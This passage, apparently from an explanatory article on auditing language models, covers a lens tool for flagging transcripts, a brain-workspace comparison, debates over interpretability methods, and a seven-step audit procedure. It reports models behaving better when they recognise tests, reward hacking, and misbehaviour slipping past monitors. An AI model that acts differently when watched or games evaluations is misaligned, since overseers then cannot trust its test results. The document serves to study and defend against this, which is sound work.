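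In a test of automated auditing, an agent used the lens to judge 18 claims about six transcripts. On four of the six transcripts, it did about as well as an agent using natural-language autoencoders, which translate activity into sentences. But on a transcript about reward hacking, the agent using the lens scored 4.5 out of 10 and the other scored 10. The comparison favours the autoencoders because researchers had used them to establish the right answers. The agent using the lens was also given the claims, so the test did not measure whether it could have thought of them.

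Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging transcripts but do not consider it sufficient for monitoring. The lens outputs single tokens, so it can miss a plan whose main idea has no single-token name, and it doesn't show how the concepts relate. Well-practised behaviour may bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does, so a model that had misbehaved often enough in training might misbehave again without the lens showing any sign of it.

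### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the study a landmark in consciousness research. They see close parallels with the theory in the J-space's limited capacity, its broad links, and its role in flexible reasoning but not in routine processing. They discussed drafts with the study's researchers and suggested experiments, so their opinion is informed but not fully independent.

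They were less sure about ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the brain's workspace. The researchers added the experiment with blended countries after the commentary's first draft, and it partly answers this doubt. The J-space's 25 active directions also seemed too many, compared with the three or four items people can hold in mind. But many of those directions stand for related words, and further tests suggested that the J-space contains only about six unrelated ideas in total, and one or two in any single layer.

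Dehaene and Naccache point out two differences that matter when mapping a model as if it were a brain. Workspace theory predicts that the brain's workspace has its own neurons with long-distance connections, while the J-space has no dedicated units. A language model also has no spontaneous activity, so it can't reproduce the signs of consciousness that researchers find in resting brains. A correlation map averaged over ordinary text is an imperfect counterpart to a resting-state map because it always measures responses to that text.

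### Simple, top-down and detailed methods

Researchers disagree about how much of this work an audit needs. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim for a complete account of how networks work. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* now recommends choosing a concrete task that tracks a real safety goal, trying the simplest methods first, and adding complexity only when they fail.

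Its main example is an earlier audit of Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. Nanda's team also regrets spending much of 2024 on making autoencoders reconstruct activity more accurately, because reconstruction accuracy was a poor guide to what they were useful for.

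Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues for studying networks from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to high-level properties such as honesty. He reasons that the behaviour of a complex system is often hard to derive from its smallest parts. The evidence for using such patterns in audits is mixed. Steering Sonnet 4.5 away from awareness of being tested exposed hidden behaviour, but steering towards honesty gave the worst result in the AuditBench table. It often made models admit to faults they did not have, which sent the auditing agent after false leads.

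The case for detailed mechanisms is that a correct account of one can predict failures that simple tests miss because no one thought to test for them. The bracket-counting circuit, for example, implied that very long lists would confuse the model. Barez and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training and testing are not robust to deceptive models, which is a reason to examine a model's internals. They also warn that partial understanding can create false confidence.

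Google DeepMind regards detailed work as one bet among several and would judge it by results on concrete tasks, but does not call for it to stop. Judging by results seems right for an audit with a deadline. The auditor should begin with simple tests and reserve detailed tracing for behaviours that are serious, reproducible and still unexplained.

### An audit procedure

The following order puts cheap, broad tests before expensive, narrow ones:

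1. **Set the terms.** Write down the behaviours of concern, the model version, the available access and the time limit. Decide in advance what size of effect will count.
2. **Test the behaviour.** Use many varied prompts, including ones that another AI model generates. If possible, repeat the tests while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested.
3. **Draw the coarse map.** Make it from two separate samples of text and keep only what appears in both. If there is an earlier version of the model, map it on the same text.
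4. **Ablate the modules.** Compare each important module with random modules of similar size and activity, and measure unrelated tasks. Then test the important modules in pairs to find backups.
5. **Look for hypotheses inside the model.** Use probes, features or the Jacobian lens, and turn anything suspicious into a prediction about the model's answers. Test it on new prompts.
6. **Trace the serious cases.** Trace a behaviour only after reproducing it, vary the prompt, and confirm the main steps by intervention.
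7. **Measure what the audit misses.** Have someone who doesn't know the answers apply the same procedure to models with planted behaviours and to clean ones.

The auditor can stop investigating a behaviour once an explanation has correctly predicted results on new prompts and intervening on the supposed cause has changed the behaviour without broadly damaging the model. If the time limit comes first, the auditor reports the behaviour as unexplained. Nanda's team aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks.

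The search for hidden behaviour needs a different stopping rule because it is never complete. The auditor can stop after running all the planned tests, following up every suspicious result, and reaching the detection rate set in advance for planted behaviours. If the audit falls short of that rate, its result is inconclusive even if it found nothing wrong.

The wording of the report should match the evidence. The numbers in these examples are invented:

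| Evidence | What the report may claim |
|---|---|
| Correlation | "Module A was more active on the prompts the model refused. We did not test whether it causes refusals." |
| Ablation with controls | "Removing module A cut refusals from 90% to 20% on these prompts. Removing similar modules cut them to 88%." |
| Confirmed circuit | "On these prompts, the answer depended on the steps described. About 30% of the influence on the answer remains unexplained." |
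| Nothing found | "We found no case of this behaviour in 3,000 prompts of the kinds listed. The same procedure found 12 of 20 planted behaviours. The model may have behaviours that we did not detect." |
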